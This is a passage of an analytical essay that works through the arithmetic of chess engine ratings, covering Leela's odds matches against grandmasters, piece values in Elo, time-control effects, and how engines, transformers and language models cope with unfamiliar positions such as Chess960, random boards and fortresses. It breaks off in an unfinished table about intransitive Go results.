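| May 2025 | Leela | knight | 3+2 | Hikaru Nakamura | 13, 2, 1 | 88% |
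| about 1 July 2025 | Leela | rook | 3+2 | Hikaru Nakamura | 7, 5, 2 | 68% |
| Nov 2025 | Leela | rook | 90+30 | 17 players in Jerusalem | 18, 8, 5 | 71% |
| Mar 2026 | Leela | queen for knight | 3+1 | Jeffery Xiong | 14 points from 34 games | 41% |

Before the odds networks, grandmasters usually won at knight odds. In *Knight Slays Dragon*, Smerdon describes beating Komodo, an engine Kaufman helped to develop, by five games to one. He lost the first game after blundering the extra knight back almost immediately. After that he exchanged pieces whenever he could, even if he lost a pawn by it, and on the second day he chose openings that locked the centre and gave the engine few chances for tactics. He put Komodo's rating advantage at 900 points. By the formula for the worth of a handicap, the knight was worth 900 + 400 × log₁₀(5) ≈ 1,180 points to him, a little more than the thousand Kaufman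 had suggested for strong players. Marcogio9, the source of the combined record for Komodo Dragon, doesn't name the three opponents, so the record may include Smerdon's match.

Two of Leela's matches against grandmasters with almost identical ratings show the effect of the odds network most clearly. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025), Navara beat the version with contempt 7–3, while Liang lost 9.5–4.5 to the odds network nine months later. In the 3+2 games alone, Leela scored 1.5 out of 6 against Navara and 8 out of 10 against Liang. That is a gain of about 430 Elo points, though from only 16 games. Nobody could have forecast this gain from the older results, even with many more games against Navara, because the training had changed.

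Benjamin, a former US champion rated 2473, had more time to think and did better. He won the first two games. After the first day, the developers raised Leela's search from 20,000 to 30,000 nodes per move, and Leela won one and drew four of the remaining five games, according to the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*. Kaufman thought the improvement might be a coincidence. Leela's performance rating for the whole match was about 2430.

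In blitz, even the strongest players lost heavily. *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that Nakamura lost 14–2, winning the first game and none of the next fifteen. *Man and machine* (The Spectator Australia, 2025) gives the same score and ranks him second in the world. His 12.5% was still better than the 4% that players in the world top 50 had scored, without a win, in 80 earlier games against the same version.

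### A performance rating from Jerusalem

The best data for testing a forecast come from an event on 29 November 2025, when 19 players at a chess club in Jerusalem played the odds bots at a 90+30 time control. They played on real boards under supervision, with prize money for wins and draws, which made the results more reliable than those of ordinary online games, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*. Leela played up to twelve games at once on a single graphics card. Seventeen of the players, rated from about 1900 to 2463, received rook odds.

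Leela's performance rating at rook odds takes three steps to calculate:

1. The score is (18 + 8/2)/31 = 22/31, or 71%.
2. That score corresponds to a rating difference of 400 × log₁₀(22/9) = 155.
3. The opponents' average rating was 2166, so the performance rating is 2166 + 155 = 2321.

If we treat the games as independent, the 95% interval runs from about 2220 to 2460. The rules of the event may also have raised the performance rating slightly, because anyone who beat Leela at rook odds in the first of their two games moved to knight odds for the second. Two players moved. If they had stayed at rook odds and won again, the rating would have been about 30 points lower.

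A forecast of results against stronger players should use only the games against weaker ones. Leela Chess Zero publishes figures for all 31 games and for the 17 against titled players, so the figures for the 14 against untitled players can be found by subtraction.

| Opponents | Games | Average rating | Leela's score | Performance rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untitled players | 14 | about 2017 | 10.5 (75%) | about 2208 |
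| Titled players | 17 | about 2289 | 11.5 (68%) | 2417 |
| All | 31 | 2166 | 22 (71%) | 2321 |

With a break-even rating of 2208, Leela should have scored 39% against the titled players, or about 6.5 points, but it scored 11.5. The forecast was right that the titled players would do better than the untitled ones, but they lost by a comfortable margin instead of winning by one.

The gap between the two performance ratings is about 210 points, with a standard error of about 115, so chance alone would produce one this large roughly one time in fourteen. We wouldn't put much weight on it by itself. But Leela Chess Zero calls the pattern normal for the odds bots, and something similar happened in a public challenge in March 2026 at queen-for-knight odds, where Leela starts without its queen and the opponent without a knight. *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) puts the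 bot's performance at 2614 on the FIDE classical scale, based on more than 400 games at 3+1, mostly against international masters and grandmasters. If a player rated 2614 would break even with the bot, higher-rated players should have beaten it. Xiong did, by 20–14 after a losing first day, but every other player rated above 2614 scored below 50%.

### Why the bots do worse than expected against weaker players

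The Leela Chess Zero project attributes the pattern to draws. A chess game is drawn if the same position occurs three times, so two players can in effect agree to a draw by moving back and forth. The odds network's estimates assume an opponent strong enough to score about half the points. If the opening goes badly, the network may put its expected score at 40%. A draw is worth 50%, so it repeats moves. Against an opponent 400 Elo points weaker than the network assumes, the Elo formula would put the expected score from the same position at 87%, so a draw gives up more than a third of a point. Weaker players tend to accept the repetition, while stronger ones play on because they expect to win.

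In an invented example, a bot with a true break-even rating of 2400 plays opponents rated 2000 and should score 91%. If a quarter of the games end in draws by early repetition, its score falls to 81%, and the usual calculation gives a performance rating of about 2250. Against 2400-rated players who decline every repetition, it scores 50%, and its performance rating is 2400. No single rating fits both results, because the expected score in the Elo formula depends only on the difference in rating.

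The forum thread *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* describes an extreme case. Just after Nakamura lost his rook-odds match against Leela at 3+2, Pablo Restrepo, an amateur with a Lichess rating of 2082, played it 14 times at the same odds and time limit. He blocked the position with pawns and shuffled his king between two squares, for dozens of moves if necessary, until the position repeated. He drew five games and lost nine, scoring 2.5 points. His expected score would have been about an eighth of a point if Leela were rated 2909, its blitz performance rating at rook odds against top grandmasters.

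Repetition probably doesn't explain the whole gap in Jerusalem. The untitled players drew 3 of their 14 games and the titled players 5 of their 17, so the weaker group didn't draw more often. Even if Leela had won its three draws against untitled players, its performance against them would have been about 2330, roughly 90 points below 2417. Also, twelve of the 17 players at rook odds were between 12 and 23 years old, and juniors are often stronger than their ratings. If most of these young players were untitled, Leela's performance against the untitled group was better than 2208.

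### Converting pieces into rating points

To forecast results at handicaps they haven't tried, developers need to know how many rating points each piece is worth. In December 2024, Leela Chess Zero published a rule of about 70 Elo for each point of material, plus about 100 for playing White, an advantage that matters more in odds games than in ordinary chess. A year later, Kaufman revised the values for pieces missing from the start of the game.

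| Missing from the start | Beginner's count | Leela Chess Zero, 2024 | Kaufman, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 3 | 3.0 | 3 |
| Bishop | 3 | 7.0 for the pair | 3.5 |
| Rook | 5 | 4.6 | 4 |
| Queen | 9 | 9.0 | 8 |

Kaufman's scale uses the pawn in front of the king's bishop as its unit. On this scale, rook odds is much closer to knight odds than to two-knight odds. The Leela Chess Zero project argues that the familiar piece values suit endgames and don't apply to the starting position.

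Nakamura's two blitz matches allow a small test of the 2024 rule. At knight odds Leela scored 87.5%, equivalent to a lead of 338 rating points. Giving a rook instead of a knight should reduce that lead by 1.6 × 70 = 112 points. Nakamura also had White in eight of the fourteen rook-odds games, which should have reduced it by about another 57 on average. That leaves a lead of 169 points, equivalent to a score of 10.2 out of 14. Leela scored 9.5. The agreement is good, but the two matches were so short that the rule could have been wrong by 250 rating points without our noticing, and Leela had faster hardware for the second one.

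Larger samples fit the rule less well. Leela's 96% score against top-50 players at knight odds implies a lead of about 550 points. Leela Chess Zero's figures for rook odds against top-50 grandmasters, also mostly at 3+2, are 39 wins, 11 draws and 9 losses, which implies a lead of 195. If the two groups of opponents were about equally strong, giving up a rook instead of a knight reduced the lead by about 350 points, where the rule gives 112. The rule also underestimates the difference between larger handicaps, judging by an early pair of rapid estimates from Leela Chess Zero. The bots using contempt performed at about 2250 on the Lichess scale at queen-for-knight odds and 1800 at full queen odds, a difference of 450 points, where the rule gives 210.

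The rule fails if we extend it to a game without a handicap. Leela Chess Zero's estimate of the classical break-even rating at knight odds is about 2600. Adding three points of material at 70 Elo each gives Leela a rating of 2810 with all its pieces. That would make it slightly weaker than Magnus Carlsen, at 2853, which nobody believes. The rule can be useful for comparing neighbouring handicaps, but the first missing piece must lower Leela's rating by far more than 70 Elo per point of material.

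The Elo value of a piece also seems to depend on who is playing. After Jerusalem, the Leela Chess Zero project estimated the classical break-even ratings as 2600 at knight odds, 2400 at rook odds and nearer 2000 at two-knight odds. With Kaufman's piece values, this gives 200 Elo points per unit, almost three times the older figure. The two-knight estimate is largely a guess (the five games played gave 1743, and three of them were against juniors). But the larger value fits Kaufman's experience that strong players gain more from an extra knight than weak ones do. Winning with an extra piece took very accurate play in Jerusalem. Nobody beat Leela with an accuracy below 97% on Lichess's measure, which compares a player's moves with Stockfish's evaluations, and some players lost with 92%.

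However, this creates a problem for the Jerusalem result. Write R for an engine's strength with all its pieces and H(r) for the worth of the handicap to an opponent rated r. Against that opponent its performance rating should be

R − H(r).

If the handicap's value H rises with the opponent's rating r, the engine should look weaker against stronger opponents, but in Jerusalem it looked about 200 points stronger. Kaufman's old observation came from people giving odds to people, and a human master would not usually offer an early draw to a much weaker player. The handicap may still be worth more to stronger players, with the repetitions and underrated juniors hiding the effect. Playing a bot that declines repetitions against opponents over a wide range of ratings would help test this.

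### How much the time limit matters

In *Queen for Knight challenge*, Whittington (2026) objected that blitz results prove nothing, because players make simple oversights with so little time, and he asked for games of 30 minutes or an hour. Kaufman replied that a bot's rating would indeed be several hundred points lower in long games, and he compared a strong grandmaster at 3+1 to a 2200 player at 30+10. He also gave two practical reasons for using blitz: few titled players will play long games for a small prize, and cheating is harder to detect in slow games.

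The most direct comparison is at rook odds. From February 2025, Leela scored 44.5 out of 59 in blitz against top-50 grandmasters with an average rating of 2714, for a performance rating of 2909. Its performance rating in the classical games in Jerusalem was 2321, which is 588 points lower. The Leela Chess Zero project notes that the quality of human play usually differs by about 500 points between these two speeds, and infers that odds games widen the gap.

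We doubt that this follows. The blitz opponents were also about 550 points stronger than the Jerusalem field, and Leela's performance tends to be higher against stronger players. If we use only the titled players in Jerusalem, the difference falls to 2909 − 2417 = 492, almost exactly the usual gap. That comparison is also imperfect, since the titled players averaged only 2289.

Results for the same player at different speeds avoid this problem but are scarce. Liang scored 2 out of 10 at 3+2 and 2.5 out of 4 in the longer games of his match, an improvement worth about 330 Elo points. Navara showed no such improvement, scoring 4.5 out of 6 at 3+2 and 2.5 out of 4 in his other games. In the queen-for-knight challenge, Leela's performance was more than 100 points higher at the initial time limits, mostly 3+0, than at 3+1. Practice explains some of that difference, because the players had got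 used to the bot before most of the 3+1 games.

The time limit can matter more than the opponent's strength. The day after Benjamin's match ended, Caruana, then second in the world, lost to the same bot at knight odds by 8.5 to 0.5. If we take Caruana's rating as 2800, Leela performed at about 3290 against him and about 2430 against Benjamin. The samples are tiny, but a difference of more than 800 points is hard to attribute to chance. A break-even rating for an odds bot therefore means little without a time limit. The Leela Chess Zero project gave its queen-odds bot a break-even range of 2000 to 2700, depending on the time limit.

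The rating scale also matters, because Lichess ratings run well above FIDE ratings. In the queen-for-knight challenge, Leela's performance in the same 3+1 games was 2582 on the FIDE blitz scale, 2860 on the Lichess blitz scale and 3036 on Chess.com's. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler reports that before the match with Navara, Leela had scored 92% in 1,123 online games at odds of the queenside knight, a performance of 2818. Subtracting the 278 points between the Lichess and FIDE blitz figures gives about 2540. Leela then scored 30% against Navara, which implies that it was 147 points weaker than he was. That agrees with 2540 if Navara was playing at about 2690, a plausible level for an elite grandmaster. After the correction for scale, Leela's results against weaker opponents therefore predicted its result against Navara quite well.

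### What the online games show

The bots had played over a million games on Lichess by December 2025. LeelaPieceOdds, which gives odds of two or more pieces, played about 105,000 of them. Sampling error is therefore small at the popular handicaps, but the players chose their opponents, handicaps and time limits.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, analyses these games at 14 handicaps, from two knights to a queen and both rooks. The author sorted them by time limit and by the human player's Lichess rating, and plotted how often people won in each rating band. To estimate Leela's rating at a handicap, the author then fitted a logistic curve,

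P(human wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(r − r₅₀))),

where r is the player's rating, k is the steepness of the curve and r₅₀ is the rating at which the human wins half the games. That midpoint is the estimate.

At the smaller handicaps, few players were strong enough to win half their games, so the midpoint lay beyond most of the data. Suppose the strongest well-represented players have a rating of 2400 and win 20% of their games. The midpoint is about 2640 if the curve is as steep as the Elo formula, and about 2880 if it is half as steep. The games provide little evidence about which steepness holds above 2400. The author thought the estimates for the smaller handicaps were too high for this reason, and guessed that all of them were too high by a couple of hundred points.

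The author also won somewhat more often than expected from the data for that rating, and wasn't sure why. One likely reason is that people who start winning move on to a smaller handicap while those who keep losing try again, so the games at any handicap would include too many by people who find it difficult. A few enthusiasts can also dominate a rating band. One spike in the graph for a missing queen and two rooks came from a single player with more than a thousand games.

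Pooling the games also hides changes in the bot. In *LeelaPieceOdds upgraded*, Kaufman estimated that a new network added about 100 Elo points on average at many of these handicaps, at least against programs that imitate people. The graphs also combine games played with either colour, though moving first is worth about 100 points by Leela Chess Zero's evaluation. The data still show that higher-rated players win more often and that players do better when the bot starts with fewer pieces. But because of these problems, the fitted ratings shouldn't be used as forecasts for grandmasters, who barely appear in the data.

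### What people expected

In a survey before Smerdon's match, three-quarters of respondents expected Komodo to win convincingly, and hardly anyone predicted a close match. Smerdon suspects that people couldn't weigh a 900-point rating advantage against an extra knight, so they considered only whichever seemed more important. One reader commented that he would expect to lose 99 games out of 100 with an extra knight against someone 800 points stronger. The Elo formula predicts almost exactly that result without the extra knight, so he had in effect given the knight no value.

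After the odds networks appeared, forecasters mostly erred the other way, by underestimating Leela. Kaufman expected rook odds in blitz to be "pretty competitive" for Nakamura, and Nakamura thought the larger handicap would make more of a difference than it did. Kaufman guessed that winning the queen-for-knight challenge would take a grandmaster-level blitz player. Leela's early results at the faster time limits were so one-sided that he allowed more time. Several grandmasters still failed before Xiong, whose FIDE blitz rating is over 2700, won the prize.

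Some of the developers' current estimates rest on very few games. The Leela Chess Zero developers treat a single knight-odds win against the top-rated player in Jerusalem (2463) as confirmation that the classical break-even rating is about 2600. Leela's expected score against him is 69% if the break-even rating is 2600 and 45% if it is 2430, as Benjamin's match suggested, so one win favours 2600 by only about three to two.

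Kaufman's next forecast was for a challenge at two-knight odds that began on 21 March 2026. The prize goes to the first titled player with more wins than losses and at least ten wins at 3+0. The Leela Chess Zero project says this handicap is probably slightly larger than queen for knight, which agrees with Kaufman's piece values (6 points against 5), but this time the bot has its own network. Kacper Drozdowski, an international master who had scored only about 30% at queen for knight, had just beaten the bot convincingly in test games at 3+1. Kaufman still expected that winning at 3+0 would take a grandmaster who had once been rated over 2700, or someone of that standard in blitz. We don't know whether anyone has claimed the prize.

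## Does playing strength carry over to unusual starting positions?

In an odds game, the engine starts from an unfamiliar position and is also behind. Testers can remove the disadvantage by giving both sides equal forces in an unfamiliar arrangement. Engines that search ahead seem to handle these positions well. Chess programs that choose moves without searching lose about 80 to 500 Elo points, and general-purpose language models often fail to produce a legal move.

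### What the unusual positions remove

The best-known variant is Chess960, also called Fischer Random. The pawns start on their usual squares, but the pieces behind them are shuffled, with Black's arrangement mirroring White's. The bishops must stand on opposite colours, and the king must stand between the rooks. There are 16 ways to place the bishops, then 6 squares for the queen and 10 pairs of squares for the knights. The rooks and king fill the last three squares, with the king in the middle. This gives 16 × 6 × 10 = 960 starting positions, including the ordinary one.

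Researchers also use stranger positions, which take away more of what a player has learned.

| Test | How the position arises | What no longer helps | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess960 | shuffled back ranks | memorised openings | material, pawns, the aim of the game |
| Random moves | each side makes ten random legal moves from the normal start | memorised openings | most of the usual structure |
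| Horde | White has 36 pawns and no king, Black has a normal army | openings and pawn structures | how the pieces move |
| Random placement | kings and other pieces go on random squares | openings and pawn structures | all the rules |

In Horde, Black can't give checkmate and wins by capturing everything White has. Random placement leaves the sides only roughly equal, so a single position may heavily favour one of them.

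A position can be new to a program and still resemble positions it was trained on. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained chess programs at DeepMind on positions from 10 million Lichess games. When they collected positions from other ordinary games, only 14.7% were already in the training data, mostly from the opening. Any program that plays whole games well must therefore handle new positions all the time. It is harder to know how well it will play when a new position doesn't resemble the old ones.

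### Chess960 without search

The DeepMind programs use a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, and don't look ahead. The network was trained on Stockfish's evaluations to predict the chance of winning after a given move in a given position. The program runs it on every legal move and plays the one with the highest predicted chance. The smallest version, with 9 million parameters, had a rating of 2054 in ordinary blitz against bots on Lichess and 1539 in Chess960, also against bots.

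A drop of 515 points would turn an even match into an expected score of about 5%. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that the shift was too great for their models, but they tested only the smallest one and don't report how many Chess960 games it played. Lichess keeps a separate rating for each variant and starts new accounts at 1500, so a rating of 1539 would be unreliable if it came from only a few games.

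A later DeepMind experiment suggests a much smaller loss. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) entered a searchless program from the earlier project, apparently the largest, in tournaments with several versions of Stockfish. It was 145 Elo points stronger than Stockfish at skill level 10 in ordinary chess and 67 points stronger at Chess960, a loss of 78 points relative to that opponent. This is a better comparison because the opponent was the same in both games, although a larger network may also adapt better than the 9-million-parameter one.

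Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained their own network of 270 million parameters on much the same data. Given a position, it outputs one move, imitating Stockfish's choice, and nothing prevents it from choosing an illegal one. It played 100 games against each of five weakened versions of Stockfish. It scored 61% in ordinary chess and 36% in Chess960, falling from third place to fifth and losing about 200 points on the paper's relative Elo scale.

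Missing opening knowledge is unlikely to explain this. To vary the games, the researchers had full-strength Stockfish play the first ten moves for both sides from each Chess960 position, so much of the opening was over when the transformer took over. It presumably misjudged middlegames in which pieces stood on unusual squares.

Separate evidence suggests that the network also carries opening habits into positions where they may not fit. Mészáros and colleagues asked it for a first move in each of the 959 non-standard starting positions. In 72% of them, it advanced the pawn on the c-file or d-file two squares. Stockfish chose one of those two moves in only 28%, and otherwise moved many different pawns depending on where the pieces were.

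Horde was much harder for the network. It came last with a score of 15%, winning 31 of 250 games with the pawns and 45 of 250 with the normal army. (The study's text gives 76 wins with the normal army, but its table shows that 76 is the total for both colours.) The network probably did better with the normal army because half the board then looks familiar and taking pieces is still a good habit, even though the aim has changed.

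### Was the gap smaller against people?

On Lichess, the same network had similar ratings in both forms of chess, 1550 in ordinary bullet (very fast) games and 1571 in Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people, like the network, depend on memorised openings and familiar patterns. Shuffling the pieces would then hurt both the network and its human opponents, whereas Stockfish searches for the best move in the same way wherever the pieces stand.

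The explanation is plausible, but the ratings hardly test it. The network's opponents were people in 57% of the Chess960 games but only 14% of the ordinary ones, so its ordinary rating comes mostly from games against bots. The Chess960 opponents were also far stronger, with an average rating of 2041 compared with 1572 in ordinary chess. The network scored 30% against them, which gives a performance rating of about 1890 by the usual formula, more than 300 points above its Lichess rating. The two figures probably differ because the opponents' ratings varied widely, which makes their average a poor basis for the formula. We can't tell whether the gap really closed from 100 games in each variant against whoever accepted a challenge. Testing that would require the same group of people to play the network in both variants.

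If the explanation is right, though, a player's weakness in an unusual position can show against one opponent but go unnoticed against another who understands the position just as poorly.

### Language models and distance from known games

General-purpose language models have read a great deal about chess without being built to play it. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, tried to find out how much of their play is memory. They can't inspect the training data of commercial models, so they used distance from known games as a substitute. They made three sets of 500 positions:

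- well-known positions, each of which occurs at least 1,000 times in a database of master games;
- positions after ten random moves by each side, none of them in the database;
- positions with both kings and up to ten other pieces a side on random squares.

Each model received the position as a line of text and had to name the best move without tools. Stockfish measured how much the move worsened the position in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. The researchers capped this loss at 1,000 and gave illegal moves the full 1,000.

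| Model | Well-known: loss, illegal moves | Random moves: loss, illegal moves | Random placement: loss, illegal moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (2023) | 648, 63% | 893, 82% | 989, 96% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 175, 14% | 514, 28% | 849, 68% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning (2025) | 56, 3% | 441, 21% | 838, 65% |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning (2025) | 9, 0% | 70, 0% | 287, 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (2025) | 14, 0.2% | 207, 8% | 729, 52% |
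| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 35, 2% | 434, 17% | 830, 72% |

The GPT rows use moves written in coordinates, and the last two rows use standard chess notation. Gemini and Claude ran at their lowest reasoning settings, so their rows don't show the best they can do. Reasoning made a large difference to GPT-5 and even eliminated its illegal moves in positions reached by random play. But GPT-5 still lost about 30 times as much per move on boards with randomly placed pieces as on well-known ones, although it wrote about five times as much text working on the random boards.

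Pleiss and colleagues read the gradient as a sign that these models depend heavily on familiar patterns and generalise poorly. But part of the increase in loss must come from the positions themselves. On a random board, pieces are often under attack from the start, and one careless move can lose a queen. Leela, which searched for two seconds per move, also did worse on some sets than others, with an average loss ranging from 4 to 54 centipawns. The researchers accept that they can't fully separate unfamiliarity from difficulty, especially since no people tried the same positions.

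They put more weight on the illegal moves, because the rules are the same in every position. We agree that this is the better evidence, but the effect looks larger than it is, partly because the side to move was in check in 54% of the randomly placed positions, against 0.4% of the well-known ones. A player in check must deal with it, so most otherwise normal moves are illegal. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 chose an illegal move in 22% of the random positions with a check and apparently in only about 1% of the others, so nearly its whole problem was failing to notice or answer a check.

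On 200 of the 500 random boards, Claude reasoned in ordinary text, against instructions, and reached the length limit for its answer. The researchers counted those answers as illegal unless they contained a legal move. Leaving them out reduces Claude's rate of illegal answers from 72% to 54%.

The effect remains despite both details. Among positions without a check, every model chose illegal moves more often on boards with randomly placed pieces than on boards reached by random play. For GPT-4o, the rate rose from 33% after random play to 52% with randomly placed pieces. These models seem to know the rules less securely when the board looks strange, and more reasoning seems to make up for much of this.

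### Legal moves, good moves and won games

Transformers can apply the rules on strange boards if they have trained on enough chess. Schultz and colleagues built a planner around a 2.7-billion-parameter language model trained only on game data. The planner looks ahead without a separate chess program to track the board, so for each move it considers, the model must write out the new position, list the legal moves there and estimate their values. If it wrote out a position incorrectly early in a line, all its later calculations in that line would be based on the wrong position.

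The researchers therefore tested it on random boards that would never arise in normal play. Its chosen move was legal on 99.6% of them, it listed 99.7% of the legal moves, and it updated the position correctly 99.6% of the time. On ordinary puzzles, all three figures were at least 99.9%, so random boards barely reduced its accuracy on the rules. The researchers didn't score the quality of its moves or have it play games from those boards.

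The transformer that imitates Stockfish shows how far legality and quality can diverge.

| Positions | Legal move | Stockfish's first choice | In Stockfish's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test positions | 100% | 56% | 94% |
| Puzzles with promoted pieces | 99.6% | 68% | 93% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96% | 23% | 89% |
| Up to 15 knights and 4 rooks against a lone king | 90% | 2% | 14% |

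Mészáros and colleagues removed every position with extra promoted pieces, such as three white queens, from the training data, so the network was not trained on puzzles like those in the second row. It found Stockfish's move in 68% of them, compared with 71% of ordinary puzzles. On the boards full of knights, it still made legal moves nine times out of ten, but its moves matched Stockfish's about as often as random ones would. We estimate that such a board offers about 70 legal moves, so a random legal move would be in Stockfish's top ten about 14% of the time.

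A knight moves the same way whatever else is on the board, except that it can't land on its own side's pieces or expose its king to check. A network can learn that from ordinary games and apply it in any position. But the value of a move depends on the whole position, so what the network learned from ordinary games may not apply to a position with fifteen knights. The 2% probably understates the network's ability, though, because with so many extra pieces, dozens of moves may win easily, and Stockfish's ranking of them is partly arbitrary.

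Scores for single moves are also hard to compare between kinds of position. A puzzle usually has one good move that stands out. A Chess960 starting position has at most 20 legal moves, and only about 12 that a sensible player would consider, so a program choosing among those 12 at random would pick one of the ten best moves 83% of the time. The network's 89% is therefore much less impressive than its 93% on puzzles.

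Whole games add another difficulty because mistakes accumulate. A program that makes a losing mistake on 1% of its moves has a 33% chance of making at least one in 40 moves. At 3%, the chance is 70%. A small decline in average move quality can therefore lead to many more losses, particularly against an engine that exploits every mistake. Illegal moves accumulate in the same way. The Stockfish imitator made legal moves 99.4% of the time in Chess960 games, which still means about one illegal attempt for every four 40-move games.

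But a game can also become more familiar as it goes on. After twenty moves of Chess960, the rooks and king may be on normal squares, and a program that got through the opening would be back in the kinds of positions it plays well. A test of starting positions alone would then exaggerate the weakness, so the only good way to forecast results in whole games is to have the program play whole games.

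### Fortresses

Even with search, an engine can misjudge some unfamiliar positions. In a fortress, one side has far more material but no way to make progress. The mathematician Roger Penrose devised an example in which White has four pawns against Black's queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns. By the beginner's count, White has 4 points and Black has 33, and Stockfish has rated the position as winning for Black.

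A beginner can see that the position is a draw. Black's king, queen and rooks are stuck behind a wall of pawns, so only the bishops can move. All three bishops are on dark squares, while White's king and pawns are on light ones, so the bishops can never attack anything. White keeps the wall intact and moves the king from one light square to another until the game ends under the fifty-move rule, which allows a draw when each side has made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move.

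Searching further doesn't help Stockfish much. The bishops have plenty of free squares, so Black can avoid repeating the position for a long time. The forced draw appears only after 100 single moves, far beyond the depth of a normal search. Every line the engine examines before then ends with Black still 29 points ahead, which it evaluates as a win. The beginner doesn't calculate any of these lines and only has to notice that dark-squared bishops can't reach light squares.

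As with missing queens, self-play from balanced openings gives developers little reason to fix this gap, because locked positions almost never arise in those games. Both copies of the engine also misjudge these positions in the same way, so neither will steer towards one to save a lost game.

If understanding fortresses gained an engine half a point in one game out of 10,000, it would add about 0.03 Elo. If 80% of games are draws, the developers would need roughly 80 million games for that gain to reach twice its standard error. If the new code slowed the search even slightly, the loss would probably outweigh the gain and the change would fail the test. An engine's Elo can therefore rise for years while the engine still misreads a position that a child understands.

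### Training on the unusual positions

Developers can fix a known gap by training on it directly. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program whose design Leela follows, learned chess by self-play from the normal starting position. DeepMind researchers later trained it from some of the positions in a family based on Penrose's puzzle. It then solved 88% of the positions they had held back, so it had evidently learned something more general than the answers to particular puzzles.

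The held-back positions had the same theme as the training positions, so the program could solve them by recognising one kind of locked board. It is therefore unclear how much more general the program became. Recognising that kind of board would help on another test that contains it, but success on these positions is weak evidence about puzzles that depend on a different idea. It also gives no reason to expect a higher rating in ordinary games, where such boards hardly ever occur.

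Results in Chess960 give a rough idea of how much training on a whole variant helps. Schultz and colleagues trained their language model on 1.2 billion Chess960 positions and 3.1 billion ordinary ones, while the older DeepMind program had trained only on ordinary chess. Without search, the two were within 3 Elo points of each other in ordinary chess, but the newer model was 70 points ahead in Chess960.

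The researchers suggest that the Chess960 training may explain the lead. That seems the most likely reason, because the two programs were evenly matched in ordinary chess. But the newer model was also about ten times as large, and each program played only about 500 games in the Chess960 tournament, so the 70-point lead could easily be off by 50 points. To isolate the effect of the training, someone would have to train two copies of the same network, one with Chess960 games and one without, and enter both in the same tournament.

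## Does strength against one kind of opponent hold against another?

A program can also face unfamiliar positions after a normal start if its opponent plays unlike anyone in its training games. This weakness can be missed in a rating, which is based on results against a particular group of opponents. The developers of DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, gave a similar warning in 2017 when they described its progress, measured in handicap stones.

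### AlphaGo's three stones

In Go, two players take turns placing stones to surround territory, and the weaker player can start with extra stones on the board. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, compared its versions this way at a conference in Wuzhen, China, in May 2017. According to Andy Okun's report on the talk, the 2016 version could give the 2015 version three stones, and AlphaGo Master, then the newest, could give the 2016 version three. The 2015 version could give four stones to the best earlier programs, such as Zen.

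Silver added that these stones don't necessarily convert into handicaps for people. Professional players suggested that this was because AlphaGo plays more loosely when it is ahead. The program maximises its chance of winning, regardless of the margin. When it is far ahead, losing a point barely lowers that chance, just as gaining a point barely raises it for a program that is far behind. A version of AlphaGo that starts three stones ahead may therefore keep giving up points until a stronger opponent has nearly caught up. A human who received three stones would presumably try harder to keep the lead. For the same reason, AlphaGo's winning margins are hard to interpret, including its half-point win over the Chinese professional Ke Jie the day before the talk.

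Training may have widened the gap between versions as well. AlphaGo Master learned entirely from games that its predecessors had played against themselves. It therefore had plenty of practice in the positions they tended to reach, and it could learn to punish mistakes that only they made. Suppose each new version of some program beats the last one 75% of the time, which is worth 191 Elo points. If 100 of those points would show up against anyone and the other 91 come from the predecessor's peculiar mistakes, ten versions later the program's rating has risen by 1,910 points and its strength against outsiders by only 1,000. (These numbers are invented, and nobody has published such a breakdown for AlphaGo.)

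Converting stones to Elo adds more uncertainty. In *DeepMind reveals latest AlphaGo's shocking strength graph*, the forum user pookpooi read the ratings of the last two versions off a photographed chart as about 3700 and 4800. That is a gap of 1,100 points for three stones, or about 367 points per stone. An online Go server counts a stone as 230 points for strong players, which would make the gap 690 points.

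AlphaGo had improved, since its Master version had won 60 games in a row against top professionals a few months earlier. But those were even games, so we can't tell from them how many handicap stones a professional would have needed.

### Three players, one rating

A single rating can get the order of players wrong, as well as the size of the gap between them. Suppose A beats B in 90% of their games, B beats C in 90% and C beats A in 90%. Each player scores 90% against one opponent and 10% against the other, for an average of 50%. Elo ratings settle where each player's predicted total score equals their actual total, so all three players end up with the same rating. The formula then predicts 50% for every pairing, which is wrong by 40 percentage points no matter how many games they play.

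Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, show how to split a table of results into a part that ratings can describe and a cyclic part that they can't. In Elo points, the method is:

1. For each pair of players, convert i's score against j into a rating difference, a(i, j), with the formula used for performance ratings.
2. Average these differences over all n players, counting zero for i against itself. This gives i's rating, r(i).
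3. Subtract the difference in ratings. The remainder, c(i, j) = a(i, j) − (r(i) − r(j)), is the cyclic part.

In the example, A leads B by 382 points and trails C by 382, so A's rating is (382 − 382 + 0)/3 = 0. The other two ratings are also zero, so the cyclic part accounts for all 382 points. Ratings describe a table perfectly only if a(i, j) + a(j, k) + a(k, i) = 0 for every three players i, j and k.

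A table of results can contain many cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. With n players there are n(n − 1)/2 pairings, and *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) states that the cyclic part of the table has (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 dimensions. For eight players, that is 21 of 28 dimensions.

Balduzzi and colleagues found a cycle among three of eight Go programs, in which each tends to beat one of the other two and lose to the other. The three are Zen and two versions of AlphaGo, one with its value network and one with its policy network.

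| Pairing | Actual score of the first program | Elo's prediction | Prediction of the extended system |
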